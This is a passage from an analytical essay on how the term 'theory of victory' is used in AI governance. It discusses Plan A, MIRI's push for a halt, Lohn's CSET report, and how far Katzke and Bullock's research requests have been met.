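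There is less evidence that the plan has influenced governments. Lawfare interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and noted that he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan. Its announcement of the interview did not say whether the estimate rose or fell. In a forum thread about *AI 2040*, one reader doubted that politicians would be persuaded by a document that discusses acausal trade, a speculative idea about cooperation between parties that can't communicate.

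MIRI's move from alignment research to campaigning for a halt is a clearer example of a change of course. Having written down its plan in 2017 may have helped its leaders see that they needed another way to reach the same goal. But a group whose research fails has good reason to try something else, with or without a theory of victory.

A funder could test the fourth claim fairly cheaply. All its assessors would rank the same applications, half of the assessors would write out their theories of victory, and then everyone would rank the applications again. If both halves changed their rankings by similar amounts, writing the theories probably had little effect. A large difference would show that the exercise changed decisions, though the funder would have to wait much longer to learn whether it improved them.

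### Spread and confusion

It is much easier to show that the term has spread than that it has improved planning. BlueDot teaches it, donors use it, and by 2026 it was appearing in work on AI and national security. In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn argued that winning the AI race does not by itself guarantee any benefit. He said policymakers also need to explain how better AI would give them a competitive advantage, and how that advantage would lead to something worth having, such as profit or military success.

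Lohn described six kinds of theory of victory, including cooperation, dominance and denial. Denial means preventing adversaries from achieving their goals, and he gave American export controls as an example. His version restores the idea of an opponent, which AI governance researchers had dropped, because the theory has to explain how one side would win despite an adversary's resistance.

This is probably not evidence that Katzke and Bullock's argument succeeded. Lohn works in security studies, where the term was already familiar, and he was writing about competition, not existential security. The two uses could also confuse people. If an official asked two advisers for a theory of victory for AI, one might offer a plan to beat China and the other a plan to stop everybody from racing.

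### Replacing the phrase

If "theory of victory" is only a new name for an old idea, replacing it with "strategy" or "theory of change" should lose nothing. Trying this in three passages gives different results.

In *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, Katzke suggested that planners evaluate their strategies against threat models and theories of victory. If "strategies" replaced "theories of victory", planners would be evaluating strategies against strategies, which is circular. "Theories of change" would not be much better, because a theory of change explains how an action produces a result, but not whether the result is good enough to count as success.

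In *What's your theory of victory for animal liberation?*, cato (2024), an anonymous animal advocate, asked readers for their "theory of change" for reaching a world with little or no animal exploitation. Replacing "theory of victory" with "theory of change" loses nothing here, because the question specifies the end state.

In the third passage, Katzke and Bullock ask people in AI governance to make their theories of victory explicit. If they had asked for theories of change, a group that trains officials could have explained how its courses lead to better laws, as funders already require. If they had asked for strategies, the group could have published its plans for the next two years. It could have done either without explaining how humanity eventually becomes safe, which was the purpose of the request.

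The term therefore adds a requirement that a plan describe success and lead all the way to it. A longer phrase could express the same requirement, and the short name is convenient only if people agree on what it includes. *Pathways to victory*, a report for animal advocates, treats a picture of victory as a necessary part of any sophisticated theory of change, so that advocates can reconsider work that contributes little to it. Katzke and Bullock also mentioned "success stories" as a related but distinct concept.

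BlueDot Impact's notes on the 2024 paper express a similar doubt, describing a theory of victory as close to what we want from a strategy, "although maybe less action-oriented". It shouldn't be less action-oriented by Katzke and Bullock's definition, which requires a strategy that prescribes action, but the criticism was fair in practice. Katzke and Bullock admitted that their AI Leviathan was underspecified, and half a year later they and Martin moved most of the instructions into separate "strategies".

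Military scholars also have difficulty distinguishing a theory of victory from a strategy. In Duyvesteyn's account, the theory of victory comes first and explains why certain actions should make an adversary give up. Strategy then adds the methods and means. But some scholars define strategy itself as a set of hypotheses about the political effects of force, which leaves little difference between the two.

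### The four requests

Katzke and Bullock ended their paper by asking for four kinds of further work. The table compares their requests with what researchers had produced by late 2026.

| Request | Relevant work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Propose new theories of victory | Plan A, and proposals for mutual sabotage | Met |
| Describe and evaluate one theory thoroughly | Plan A, and MIRI's draft agreement for a halt | Thorough descriptions, but less independent evaluation |
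| Find which theories are compatible | Delaney and colleagues' comparison of nine visions | Partly met, mainly for policy objectives |
| Map the theories that different actors hold | Surveys and lists of views, without a public map of named organisations | Largely unmet |

Plan A is new mainly in how it combines existing ideas. It limits AI development as a moratorium would, but raises the limit over time. Its ending resembles an AI Leviathan that several states create together, except that human governments still make the everyday decisions. It is also far more detailed than anything in the 2024 paper, with a year-by-year account and more than a dozen supplements on topics such as verification and economics.

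Much of the available evaluation comes from people close to the plan. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one contributor, who had worked on it for many months, said it wasn't the best plan they had seen but was the best anyone had written up in such detail. They thought working through it had revealed a huge number of important considerations. They also suggested a competitive alternative that would restrict the supply of computing power more heavily and let algorithms improve, which they thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Although it comes from someone who helped produce the plan, their account is some evidence that writing out a complete plan helps people think.

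Delaney and colleagues did the most to answer the third request. But they compared policy objectives, which is less useful for judging whether two whole plans can be carried out at the same time, for example whether one country can prepare a national AI project while negotiating a halt.

None of this shows that the 2024 paper caused the later work. Barnett and Scher cited it only briefly, and the AI Futures Project presented Plan A as a move into planning after its earlier forecasting. Researchers had many other reasons to write such plans as AI advanced, and some would probably have done so without the paper.

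The unmet request matters most for the claim about conflicts, because a donor who wants to know whether two of the groups she funds have incompatible plans still has to ask them. Delaney and colleagues mapped views, and Rethink Priorities asked individuals for theirs, but neither produced a public guide to which organisations are working towards which outcome. Even people inside the field can be unsure, as in the disagreement over whose plan *Have we already lost?* describes.
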